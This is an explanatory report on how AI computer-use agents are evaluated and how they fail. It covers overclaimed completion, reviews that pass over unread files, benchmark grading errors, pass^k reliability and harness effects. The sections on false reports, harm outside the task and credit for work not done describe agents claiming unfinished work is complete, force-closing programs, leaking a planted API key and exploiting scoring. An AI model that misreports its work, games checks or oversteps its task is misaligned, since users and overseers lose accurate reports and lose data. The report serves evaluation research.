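A stronger agent is more likely to be right when it says it has completed a task, but it may also be less likely to admit failure. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on the same 361 computer tasks. Qwen3.7-Plus solved 290 tasks, and 80.7% of its completion claims were right. The much smaller UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 113, and 44.9% of its completion claims were right. But UI-TARS declared failure 142 times, and Qwen never did. The two models come from different developers, so something other than ability may explain the difference.

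Agents also trust success messages too easily. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on returning an item on a shopping site. The researchers faked a message that the return had gone through, and the agent stopped at step 5 without checking the order's status. A person might also believe the message, but the order page would have revealed the problem. Under altered conditions like this, Claude Opus 4.7 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, while most of the other text-based agents did so almost every time. Even so, 55% of the runs that Opus 4.7 declared complete had failed.

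### Claims to have read everything

Some false reports contradict information the agent already has. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a billing service. All the files fit in each model's context window. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line that appeared only in that file.

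In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. Its report was misleading in 80.4% of those runs. In most of the misleading reports, the agent claimed to have read every file, and in the rest it didn't mention the unread ones. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8%, but users could tell from their reports that someone had to look again.

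When agents had to delegate parts of the review to subagents (other agents they direct), most models opened more files, but their reviews were no more honest about the remaining gaps. Depending on the model, 83–100% of the incomplete reviews were still misleading.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards a convincing report whether or not the agent did the work, but they didn't test this. The rates they report are probably higher than they would be on everyday tasks, because they made the file sets demanding after simpler ones failed to produce the behavior reliably. They also didn't test GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2.

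An agent could make the same mistake on the invoice job. It could open 2,000 of the 3,000 messages, enter 14 invoices and report that it had gone through the whole mailbox. The employee couldn't tell from the final report, but could catch the mistake by comparing the number of messages in the mailbox with the number in the agent's activity log.

Agents can also overstate what a successful check proves. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), a coding agent had to add the same indexes to new, rebuilt and recovered database tables. Two tests passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But its code skipped the indexes under a condition the tests hadn't covered.

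### Where failed attempts go wrong

Agents spend little of their effort correcting mistakes. *OSWorld 2.0* categorized what its agents did on long desktop tasks, and recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of the activity for every model examined. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair. Checking results took another 9.8% on average. The agents failed most of the tasks, so the low share doesn't mean they had few mistakes to correct. XLANG Lab also found attempts in which an agent noticed a problem and didn't change its plan.

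Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for the first decisive mistake in 122 genuine failures from five benchmarks:

| Type of mistake | Failures | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and feedback | 48 | Repeated an action that had no effect (36), stopped too early (8), missed or botched a check (4) |
| Planning | 43 | Got stuck in a planning loop (20), broke the task's instructions (18), relied on a feature that didn't exist (5) |
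| Execution | 17 | Chose the wrong place or control on the screen (9), gave a tool the wrong input (6), lost earlier information (2) |
| Other | 6 | |
| Unclear | 8 | |

The largest group of the 122 failures consists mostly of failures in which the agent didn't react when an action had no effect. In one attempt, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Only 12 failures came from stopping too early or from a poor check, and only nine came from clicking in the wrong place or on the wrong control, which was one of the main weaknesses in 2024.

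The exact counts are uncertain because the reviewers often disagreed about causes. Many of the runs come from a collection published in 2025, so newer agents may fail in different ways.

Dong and colleagues point out that a simple program could catch the most common mistake by flagging repeated actions that leave the screen unchanged. They haven't tested such a program, and it would need to allow for pages that load slowly.

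### Harm outside the task

An agent can finish a task and still cause damage that it doesn't report. XLANG Lab added eight kinds of side-effect check to some of its tasks, to detect problems such as exposed passwords, damaged documents, and users who have gained administrator rights.

In one task, an agent published a project on a code-sharing site, including a file that contained an API key, a secret code that gives access to a service. The key was a fake planted for the test, but a real one could let strangers use the owner's account. In another task, an agent saw that the computer had only about 398 MB of disk space left but downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway, filling the disk. A completion score may not reflect either problem. *OSWorld 2.0* gives no overall failure rate for these checks.

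GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 sometimes used workarounds. In 216 attempts, they read an application's hidden data about 14% of the time and bypassed the visible interface about 33% of the time. Opus 4.7 bypassed the interface in 45 of its 108 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 27 of its 108. Most of the difference came from Opus 4.7 changing system settings.

XLANG Lab calls all of these behaviors unsafe, which seems too broad. Reading a web page's hidden data may be harmless, but forcing a program to close can destroy unsaved work. The two models forced programs to close in 23 attempts. In one, the agent repeatedly killed the office program LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

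### Succeeding every time

Researchers measure an agent's consistency with pass^k, the chance that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*,

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent with a 90% chance of succeeding on each attempt has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which for the same agent is almost 100% over eight attempts.

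A 90% average can also come from an agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Its pass^8 and pass@8 would both be 90%, because retrying would never change the result. An employer would probably prefer this agent, since the employer could learn which tasks not to give it.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and changes to hotel bookings. Each model tried every task 20 times. An attempt failed if the agent left out a required change to the records or made an extra one.

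| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks with 20 successes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Opus 5 succeeded 20 times in a row on 241 tasks (47.5%). If it had an independent 66.5% chance of success on every attempt, it would have done so on only about 0.03% of tasks, so its failures are concentrated in the remaining tasks. Kimi K3 scored nine points lower on single attempts but succeeded every time on only 89 tasks. Qwen succeeded at least once on 89.4% of the tasks, and on more than three quarters of them it had both successes and failures.

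Measuring pass^k takes many attempts. Ten are too few to estimate pass^8 on one task, though averaging over many tasks reduces the error. The usual estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from the agent's successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all its attempts. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts, so the estimate for *k* = 8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* treats this as the chance that eight users in a row are served well, but an agent with a true success rate of 80% would serve eight in a row well about 17% of the time.

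In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) used OSWorld to study three reasons why an agent's repeated attempts at a task can differ: randomness during the run, ambiguous instructions, and changes in the agent's approach. They found that consistency depends on both how the task is worded and how much the agent's approach varies. They recommend letting agents ask about unclear instructions. Users can also reduce the need for such questions by writing clearer instructions.

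Retrying fixes fewer mistakes than readers might infer from pass@k. For four models in the office test, 29–54% of losses came from items the model got wrong on every attempt.

In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equaled its pass@3 on one group of tasks. It solved each of those tasks on either all three attempts or none, so retrying would not have helped. In real work, retrying can also cause harm, because a second attempt at a refund might pay the customer twice.

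### Does a final check help?

An agent's final check of its own work helps a lot but still misses many errors. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work by typing commands. For each attempt, they recreated the computer's state at the point where the agent first had a complete solution, tested that solution and compared the result with what the agent's own checks had shown.

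The agents checked their work in 99.5% of these attempts. When a check showed an error, there was one 92.7% of the time. But the checks detected only 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49.4% of the errors they detected, so they fixed roughly 30% of the wrong solutions. Accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one.

When a check found no error, the solution was correct only 51.5% of the time, so a clean check was weak evidence. This is partly because the tasks were hard, since the averages imply that only about 31% of first solutions were correct. If the tasks had been easy enough for 90% of first solutions to be correct, about 95% of those that passed the same checks would have been correct.

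Training can improve these checks. Luo and colleagues had a smaller model produce a solution and a stronger model check and repair it, then trained the smaller model on the checks and repairs. This raised the success rates of three models by 10 to 17 points.

These results may not carry over fully to office work. A faulty program often produces an error message, but a misread invoice amount doesn't.

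The evidence on using a second model to check an agent's work is mixed. Advani used five models to judge whether customer-service agents had succeeded. Given one false success and one real one, even the best judge identified the false one only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success, and giving them the exact task requirements didn't help.

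Simple classifiers trained on labeled examples got about 83% of such pairs right. If a company had time to review one attempt in ten, one of these classifiers would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and its accuracy fell sharply when it was moved between airline and retail conversations.

Other judges do much better. The Odysseys checker, which judges one requirement at a time, agreed with people on 92.6% of attempts. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach, using separate criteria for each task and the most relevant screenshots to judge each criterion. The Odysseys result isn't directly comparable with Advani's, because it covers all kinds of attempts, including obvious failures. Advani's judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also older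 than today's best models.

A second model is probably most useful when it can look at evidence the first agent didn't use. In the invoice job, it could compare the amounts in the finance system with suppliers' monthly statements. That would reveal a misread amount or a missing invoice even if the first agent's report sounded certain.

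## How often is a benchmark score wrong?

About 15% of the failures that benchmarks record may not be the agent's fault. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. In 23 of them, the agent had done the task correctly or the task was broken. Scores can also be too high, because some automatic judges mark more than a fifth of failed attempts as successes. Even a score without such errors depends on the harness. Among the best models in one large test, switching harnesses changed the score about as much as switching models.

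Dong and colleagues divide the process of producing a score into four stages: building the task, recording the attempt, judging it and reporting the result. A fault at any stage could make the score misleading, even if the agent did the invoice job without a mistake. The test's copy of the finance form might have a broken Submit button, or the record might leave out the confirmation page. The checker might reject "2,300" because it accepts only "$2,300.00". The published table might not mention that the agent had three tries.

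### An audit of 150 failures

For their July 2026 audit, Dong and colleagues used only published attempts. They took 57 from three agents' runs on OSWorld-Verified and 93 from a public collection of web attempts. The web attempts came from WebArena, VisualWebArena (web tasks that depend on pictures), WorkArena (office administration in software from the company ServiceNow) and AssistantBench (research questions on the open web).

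Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, reviewed the reasoning, actions and screenshots from every attempt without seeing each other's answers. They labeled each attempt as a genuine failure, correct work that the checker had rejected, a broken task, or unclear. They also named a cause for each genuine failure, most often poor planning or not reacting to what the screen showed.

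Two groups of people then labeled 104 of the attempts, again without seeing anyone else's answers. These were all 74 attempts on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause, plus a random sample of 30 on which they agreed. The final label was the human groups' answer where they agreed and a majority vote where they didn't. For the other 46 attempts, it was the answer the two models shared.

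| Benchmark | Attempts scored as failures | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The checker rejected correct work in 10.7% of the attempts, and the task was broken in 4.7%. The 95% interval for the overall rate of wrong verdicts is 10.4% to 22.0%.

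In one WebArena task, the agent had to find which of the top ten posts in a forum recommended a single book. It listed all five correctly, but the checker, which compares text too rigidly, failed it. An OSWorld task about the battery percentage was impossible because the virtual computer had no battery. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from the next.

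The differences between benchmarks are uncertain because the samples are small. With intervals calculated the same way, WebArena's true error rate could be from about 10% to 42%, and WorkArena's could be as high as 14%. WorkArena's good result is still plausible because its checker reads specific fields in the software's records rather than interpreting a written answer.

The overall rate also depends on who does the labeling, which the 95% interval doesn't reflect. On the 104 attempts that everyone labeled, one of the models labeled 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, while one of the human groups labeled 20.2% as wrong. Most of these attempts were hard cases, so people would probably agree more often on a typical sample.

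Wrong verdicts can change a score by several points. Suppose an agent scores 60% on 100 tasks, and the audit's rates apply to its 40 failures. About four of those failures would be correct work marked wrong, and about two would come from broken tasks. Counting the four as successes and leaving out the two broken tasks raises the score to about 65%.

As agents improve, wrong verdicts probably make up a larger share of their recorded failures, because even a better agent will be marked as failing a broken task. If three tasks in 100 are broken, they make up 5% of the failures of an agent that scores 40%, but 30% of the failures of an agent that scores 90%. The audit's web attempts came from a collection published in 2025, so the rate could be higher among the failures of today's best models.

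Dong and colleagues sampled only recorded failures, so their results can't show how many recorded successes were false. Correcting only the failures makes every agent look better.

### Repairing the tasks

XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld's tasks before releasing them in April 2024, but AI companies and other users still reported about 300 problems over the next 15 months. A team of about ten people spent roughly two months on repairs before the lab released OSWorld-Verified in July 2025.

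Some tasks no longer worked because websites had changed. One needed a file that an internet speed test no longer offered, and other sites had started to block automated visitors. The lab switched some tasks to similar sites with less protection against bots.

Other tasks could go wrong before the agent started. In one, the agent had to paste a screenshot at the cursor. A setup program was meant to put the cursor on the ninth line by pressing the down key eight times, but if the word processor was still loading, the cursor ended up in the wrong place.

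Many instructions had more than one reasonable meaning. "Fill all blank cells" doesn't specify a range. A request to switch off Bluetooth is ambiguous on a computer where Bluetooth isn't available, because the agent could report either that it succeeded or that the task is impossible.

Checkers also rejected valid solutions that their developers hadn't thought of. One task is to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, which have an empty line between them. An agent should pass whether or not it also changes the spacing of that line. The lab had marked another task, changing the background of a code editor, as impossible, but agents could do it by installing an extension. The repaired checkers accept more solutions and ignore harmless differences, such as a missing dollar sign in a column of prices.

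Before the repairs, research teams ran their own copies of the benchmark. Some had changed the tasks, and the speed of a team's computers could affect its results. XLANG Lab therefore set up a shared testing platform in the cloud, in addition to fixing the tasks.

The repairs helped but didn't remove all the faults. Dong and colleagues found ten wrong verdicts out of 57 in OSWorld attempts from runs on the repaired version.

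### What the record leaves out

Correcting a verdict requires a good record of the attempt. Dong and colleagues tested this by having the two models label the attempts again without the screenshots. GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and Claude Sonnet changed 13. GPT-5.5 detected 8 cases in which the checker had rejected correct work, down from 14, and Claude Sonnet detected 6, down from 10. A model reviewer given only text and actions would therefore miss around 40% of the errors of this kind that it would catch with screenshots.

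WebArena-Verified, ServiceNow's repaired version of WebArena, saves the messages that pass between the browser and the website, according to its project page. If someone later finds a fault in the checker, they can fix it and rescore old attempts without running the agent or the website again.

### Correct work that the checker rejects

*WebArena Verified* (2025), the paper behind that project, describes a review of all 812 WebArena tasks. In one task, the agent has to report the number of successful orders for each month from January to May. The new checker converts month names to a standard form before comparing them, so it accepts an answer that mixes "Jan", "Feb" and "March". For the one agent the researchers tested, the repairs reduced wrongly rejected answers by about 11%.

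Such errors can also distort comparisons between agents. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks under four sets of conditions, then had people review every failure. The reviewers found that 47 of the 468 recorded failures (10%) were correct attempts, close to the 10.7% in the July audit.

In all four conditions, GPT-5.5 had a memory aid that tracked its progress, and in two it also had written guidance on the tasks. In the two conditions without guidance, the checker passed 49 of its attempts with a 15-step limit but only 43 with a 25-step limit, so extra steps appeared to make the agent worse. Human review raised the totals to 58 and 57, which showed that almost all of the apparent drop came from the checker's errors. Gan and colleagues reviewed only attempts the checker had failed, so their corrections, like those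 of the July audit, could only raise a score.

Language models also reject correct work when they act as judges. On ShellBench, Koc and colleagues asked people to grade a sample of requirements that GPT-6.1 Sol had judged. People disagreed with 16 of the 80 "fail" verdicts and 12 of the 198 "pass" verdicts. An attempt fails if any requirement is marked "fail", so wrong "fail" verdicts may make ShellBench scores too low. GPT-6.1 Sol is also one of the models under test, and the researchers didn't check whether it judges its own work differently.

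### Credit for work not done

The opposite error, passing an attempt that failed, is common with some model judges. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* compares three judges with human labels. WebVoyager's judge passed at least 45% of the attempts that people had labeled failures. WebJudge, which Xue and colleagues built for Online-Mind2Web, passed at least 22%. The paper's own researchers, most of them at Microsoft, built a new judge that passed between 1% and 8%.

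These rates can inflate a score considerably. If an agent completes half of its tasks, a judge that passes 22% of failures would score it at about 61%, and one that passes 45% would score it at about 73%. These figures assume that the judge never rejects correct work. Such rejections would partly offset the inflation.

The researchers blame much of the problem on how judges handle screenshots. A judge may overlook the important screenshot if it gets every one from a long attempt, or may not receive it at all if it gets only the last few. The researchers' own judge grades each attempt twice, once with the screenshots and once without. A difference between the two grades can reveal that the agent claimed something the screenshots don't support.

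Programs that grade agents can also give undeserved credit. ServiceNow describes a WebArena task that required the agent to report some data, but the original checker tested only whether the agent had reached the right page, so an agent could pass without reporting the data.

Before releasing *OSWorld 2.0*, XLANG Lab looked for loopholes like the one in the walking-route task, which would have accepted a driving route. Coding agents wrote tests to check whether an agent could earn credit without doing the task, and people looked for shortcuts through files and hidden application data. The lab also tested each model judge on correct results and on wrong results that looked similar. No task gets more than half of its score from a model judge.

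Older benchmarks had much weaker protection. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches a benchmark's code for weaknesses and then tries to exploit them. They applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks, including WebArena and OSWorld, and it got a nearly perfect score on nine of them without solving any tasks.

The system found 219 flaws. In some benchmarks, the agent could change files that the checker relied on. In others, the agent could access the answers, or the checker accepted any text with the right keywords. Many of these flaws were fixable. On four of the better-designed benchmarks, repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. After at most three rounds, the system could no longer exploit WebArena or OSWorld, though another method might still work.

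This research shows that cheating was possible, but not how often agents did it. Wang and colleagues cite a METR finding that two models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, exploited the scoring in more than 30% of evaluation runs without being told to. They also mention IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on a software benchmark. It copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project's history. Counting those answers as failures would lower its score to about 61%.

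Benchmarks can report exploits alongside their scores. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, used language models to read every attempt on its leaderboard. It counts an exploit only if the agent's commands show that it was trying to get the score without doing the work. People checked each case by hand, and the benchmark published the full list, including exploits that failed or that the agent later reversed.

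### How much the harness matters

ShellBench measures the effect of the harness directly, because Koc and colleagues ran almost every model in the same five harnesses. The December 2026 edition covers 84,600 attempts, up from 53,100 in November.

The best and worst models were typically 47.9 points apart within a single harness, while the best and worst harnesses were typically 8.3 points apart for a single model. Someone choosing between a strong model and a weak one can therefore mostly ignore the harness. But among the five highest-scoring models, the typical gap was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 points between harnesses. Models picked for their high scores are bound to be close together, but people are most likely to compare these models.

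| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | 64.7% | 62.4% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6% | 61.1% | 60.0% | 54.1% | 63.7% |

GPT-6 Astra beats Fable 5.2 by 4.7 points in OpenAI's Codex and loses to it by 7.6 points in Anthropic's Claude Code. A company could truthfully publish either result. Astra scores highest in Pi and Fable 5.2 in Hermes, so neither model does best in its own developer's harness. The standard deviation across repeated runs was usually less than three points, so chance can explain some of the smaller gaps but probably not a ten-point gap.

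A low score in one harness may also come from a technical fault. Gemini 4 Carbon failed every requirement in about 13% of its attempts in Pi and Claude Code, compared with at most 1.3% in the other three harnesses. Koc and colleagues take such a failure as a sign that the agent delivered nothing. They can't tell whether the model, the harness or the computers running the test caused these failures, but the pattern suggests that Gemini's two lowest scores are poor measures of the quality of its work.

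A single setting can also change a score. On *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of tasks when it could send several actions in one step and 13.9% when it could send only one. Its partial score was about 49% both times. The difference in completion is about five of the 108 tasks, so some of it may be luck.

### What to ask of a published score

A reader should find out the metric, harness, step limit, cost and number of runs behind any published score, and who ran the test.

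Success rates are easy to confuse because a table could use that label for different metrics and numbers of runs. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra succeeds in 62.5% of single attempts, at least once in three attempts 75.1% of the time, and in all three attempts 48.8% of the time.

The number of tasks limits precision too. If an agent completes a share *p* of *n* tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly

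1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 32% on the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. Repeating the same tasks reduces the effect of luck in each attempt, but not the uncertainty from having only 108 tasks. Two agents that do the same tasks can be compared somewhat more precisely than this margin suggests.

A higher step limit can more than double a score. In XLANG Lab's tests on OSWorld-Verified, o3 scored between 9.1% and 23.0% depending on the limit.

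The cost of running a model matters because developers can often raise its score by letting it reason for longer. GPT-6.2 Astra averages 58.8% on ShellBench over three levels of reasoning effort, below GPT-6 Astra's 62.5%. At the highest level, however, GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 66.4% to 64.3%.

Dong and colleagues recommend reporting the cost per verified success, the total cost divided by the number of successful attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol passes 61.4% of ShellBench attempts at an estimated $0.19 each, or about $0.31 per success. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate is about one point higher, but it costs $1.10 per attempt, or about $1.76 per success. For most everyday tasks, the extra point is unlikely to be worth paying almost six times as much.

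Finally, the same agent can get very different scores from its developer and from an outside tester. OpenAI reported that its Operator agent completed 87% of WebVoyager tasks. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) found that it completed 68.6% of tasks in a revised version with fixed rules and human graders.

Their review of the original 643 tasks found many points where testers could make different choices. More than 75 tasks contained dates that had passed or soon would, and testers moved them forward by different amounts. A later date can require more clicks through a booking calendar. One task told the agent to "book" a hotel when the task's author only wanted it to find one. Testers also worked from different countries, where the same site may look different, and had different rules for attempts that ran into a CAPTCHA.

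The 18-point gap doesn't prove that OpenAI exaggerated, because Akkil and colleagues used a harder version of the test. They removed easy questions, which made up about 15% of the original tasks, and failed the agent if it left the named website. Several of them also work for Emergence AI, which develops its own web agent. In their test, Operator completed every task on Apple's website but only 35% of those on Booking.com, so someone who wants an agent to book hotels would learn more from the Booking.com score than from either average.

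## Why did language models miss items when many matched?

In 2024, language models seemed to look up matching items one at a time, and each match was harder to find than the one before. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, never listed all 20 matches in a text of about 10,000 tokens. By autumn 2026, the best models almost always picked out the right one of eight near-identical passages in texts up to a hundred times as long. Picking out one passage is a different task from listing all eight, so this is only partial evidence that the old weakness is gone.

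Agents also miss items in office work, such as the job applicants' CVs in OSWorld 2.0. Some of those CVs were behind links or passwords, so those misses don't show how well a model can read a list. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reading by itself in *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps*. They gave models a text that contained every item and asked for all the matching ones.

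### Random numbers and fictional students

The researchers used two kinds of text. One is a list of randomly generated pairs, each with a ten-digit key and a whole-number value, such as key 1532968704 with value 78. A typical question asks for all the keys with the value 0.

The other is a set of fictional student résumés, which the researchers generated with GPT-4o. Each gives a name, age, university, grade average, interest and one-line introduction. Hallie Turner, for example, is 21, graduated from New York University and likes basketball. A typical question asks for every student who graduated from Tokyo University of Agriculture and Technology.

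The matches were at random places in the text, and the models weren't told how many there were. The keys could be listed in any order, but an answer counted only if it contained every match and nothing else, so 19 keys out of 20 scored zero. The models answered directly in at most 512 tokens, which is enough to write 20 keys but not to go through 100 items in writing first.

The table shows how often two of the five models gave an exactly complete list.

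| Matching items | GPT-4o, 100 pairs | GPT-4o, 1,000 pairs | GPT-4o, 100 résumés | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1,000 pairs | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 100 résumés |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60% | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| 5 | 98% | 45% | 65% | 66% | 36% |
| 10 | 85% | 5% | 0% | 18% | 8% |
| 20 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |

Each figure comes from 100 questions, so a score near 50% could be off by about ten points, but the overall decline is far larger.

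None of these texts was long by the standards of the time. The 1,000 pairs came to about 10,000 tokens and the 100 résumés to about 6,000, while GPT-4o's context window held 128,000. A company that checked only whether its documents fit would have expected no trouble.

The format doesn't explain the failures either. Yu and colleagues also tried plain sentences, tables, and putting the question before the text, and saw no significant difference.

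GPT-4o scored only 60% when one pair among 1,000 matched, but when the researchers asked it simply to look up a key from its value, it was right every time, even among 3,000 pairs. Asking for "all the keys" without saying how many there were apparently made the search harder, even when there was only one.

### What the wrong answers looked like

Yu and colleagues sorted wrong answers into three types. In over-selection, the model lists every match but adds wrong items. In under-selection, it lists only correct items but misses some matches. In mis-selection, it misses some matches and adds wrong items.

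With ten matches among 100 résumés, 75% of GPT-4o's answers were under-selections, which only left out matches, and 25% were mis-selections, which left out matches and also included wrong names. It never listed all ten matches plus extra names. On the hardest lists, with 20 matches among 1,000 pairs, mis-selections rose to 83%.

Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest model in the test, could write a long list but had trouble separating the students who matched from those who didn't. When all ten students in a set had attended the university in question, it gave a complete answer 98% of the time. When only five of the ten had, it succeeded 27% of the time.

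### Is the scoring rule to blame?

A rule that fails a list for one missing item will produce lower scores on longer lists, even if each item is equally easy to find. But that effect is too small to explain the results. GPT-4o completed 98% of the five-match lists among 100 pairs. A 20-match list is like four of those in a row, so if each item had stayed equally easy, GPT-4o should have completed

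0.98⁴ ≈ 92%

of the 20-match lists. It completed 50%. On the résumés, its 65% with five matches would predict 0.65² ≈ 42% with ten, and the real figure was 0%. The calculation treats errors as independent, which they probably weren't, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that individual items became harder to find as the number of matches grew.

Yu and colleagues tested this more directly. They gave the model all the matching keys except one and asked it to find the missing one, which could be anywhere in the text. The model had to find only one key, however many matched.

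| Matching keys among 1,000 pairs | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 99% | 61% |
| 10 | 42% | 90% | 43% |
| 30 | 25% | 49% | 16% |
| 100 | 1% | 8% | 1% |

GPT-4o almost always found the third of three keys but found the tenth of ten less than half the time. This is the paper's strongest evidence that later matches are harder to find, because these questions have one-item answers, so strict scoring of long lists can't affect the results.

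The researchers attribute the misses to a condition that gets longer with each match found. To find the first key, a model only has to look for a value of 0. To find the tenth, it must also exclude the nine keys already listed. Listing 20 keys takes 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19 = 190 exclusions, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of matches.

This explanation is plausible but still a guess. If it is right, models should often fail by repeating a key already on the list. Counting those repeats would be an easy way to check.

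### Why five lookups were easier than five matches

GPT-4o did well on questions that take several steps, even though they sound harder than "find all the keys with the value 0". In one test, the model had to look up five keys, join their values into a string, append five given digits to make a new key, and look up that key's value. For example, if the values were 3, 1, 8, 2 and 6 and the given digits were 85467, the new key would be 3182685467.

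Among 100 pairs, GPT-4o did this perfectly. Among 1,000 pairs, it formed the right key 94% of the time and gave the right final value 97% of the time. Of the weaker models, Llama 3.1 70B managed both parts in only 50% of cases, and Phi-3.5-mini almost always failed.

According to Yu and colleagues, the difference is whether the question can be split up. "How old are Jack, Lee and James?" splits into three searches, each for a named person. "Who is 20 years old?" names nobody, so the only way to split it is to ask about each person in the text. The number of steps then depends on the length of the text, not on the question.

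That distinction helps predict which office jobs will go wrong. Checking five named suppliers' invoices is easier than finding every invoice from suppliers in Portugal, even though both might produce a list of five.

The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because the prompt for the five-step questions told the models to think step by step, while the prompt for the matching questions didn't. Some of GPT-4o's advantage on the five-step questions may come from writing out its steps. The researchers also found that prompts that made GPT-4o check every item and keep a running list restored most of its accuracy, which supports this explanation.

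Older benchmarks didn't reveal the problem, mainly because they used too few matches. RULER, an earlier set of long-text tests, included a task that required finding several values for one key, and models handled it. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model that fails with thirty matches may still find three easily.

### Looking inside a small model

The researchers examined the internal workings of Phi-3.5-mini to find out what happens during the search. A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Phi-3.5-mini has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 3,072 numbers.

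A linear probe is a simple program that researchers train to predict one fact from those numbers, using only weighted sums. If the probe predicts correctly on new examples, the hidden state must contain that fact in an easily readable form.

The experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers made lists of up to 100 pairs in which three keys had the value in question.
2. They wrote the three correct keys after the question, as if the model were partway through its answer.
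3. They recorded the hidden states at the token just before each of the three keys, which is where the model has to decide what comes next.
4. For each layer, they trained a probe on 1,600 examples to predict the first digit of a key, and tested it on 400 others. Guessing would be right about one time in ten.

Just before the first key, the probe predicted that key's first digit well from about layer 14 onward, but it did badly on the second and third keys at every layer. If the model had collected all three matches before it started to answer, the probe should have found some trace of the other two.

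The researchers then probed for the second and third keys, each at the point just before that key. Accuracy fell each time. The model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the current one, followed the same pattern. Before the first key, most of the attention went to the first match and little to the other two. Before the later keys, attention to the correct match was weaker.

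Yu and colleagues take this as proof that the model retrieves items one by one. For Phi-3.5-mini, the evidence is good but not quite proof, because a linear probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated way.

It is much less certain that the finding applies to stronger models. The researchers chose Phi-3.5-mini because it is small and its scores had followed similar trends to those of larger models. But in the last-item test with three matches among 100 pairs, it found the third key only 22% of the time, while GPT-4o found it every time. The probes may show why a weak model fails at the second or third match without showing what GPT-4o does at the tenth. The last-item results suggest that larger models also find later items harder, but don't show why.

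The researchers also acknowledge that all of their data is synthetic. In a real mailbox, the matches would be worded differently, and some would be debatable. The lists had clear boundaries between items, which probably made them easier than most office documents. The paper points out that a person would use a database query for structured data like this.

### Picking one passage out of eight

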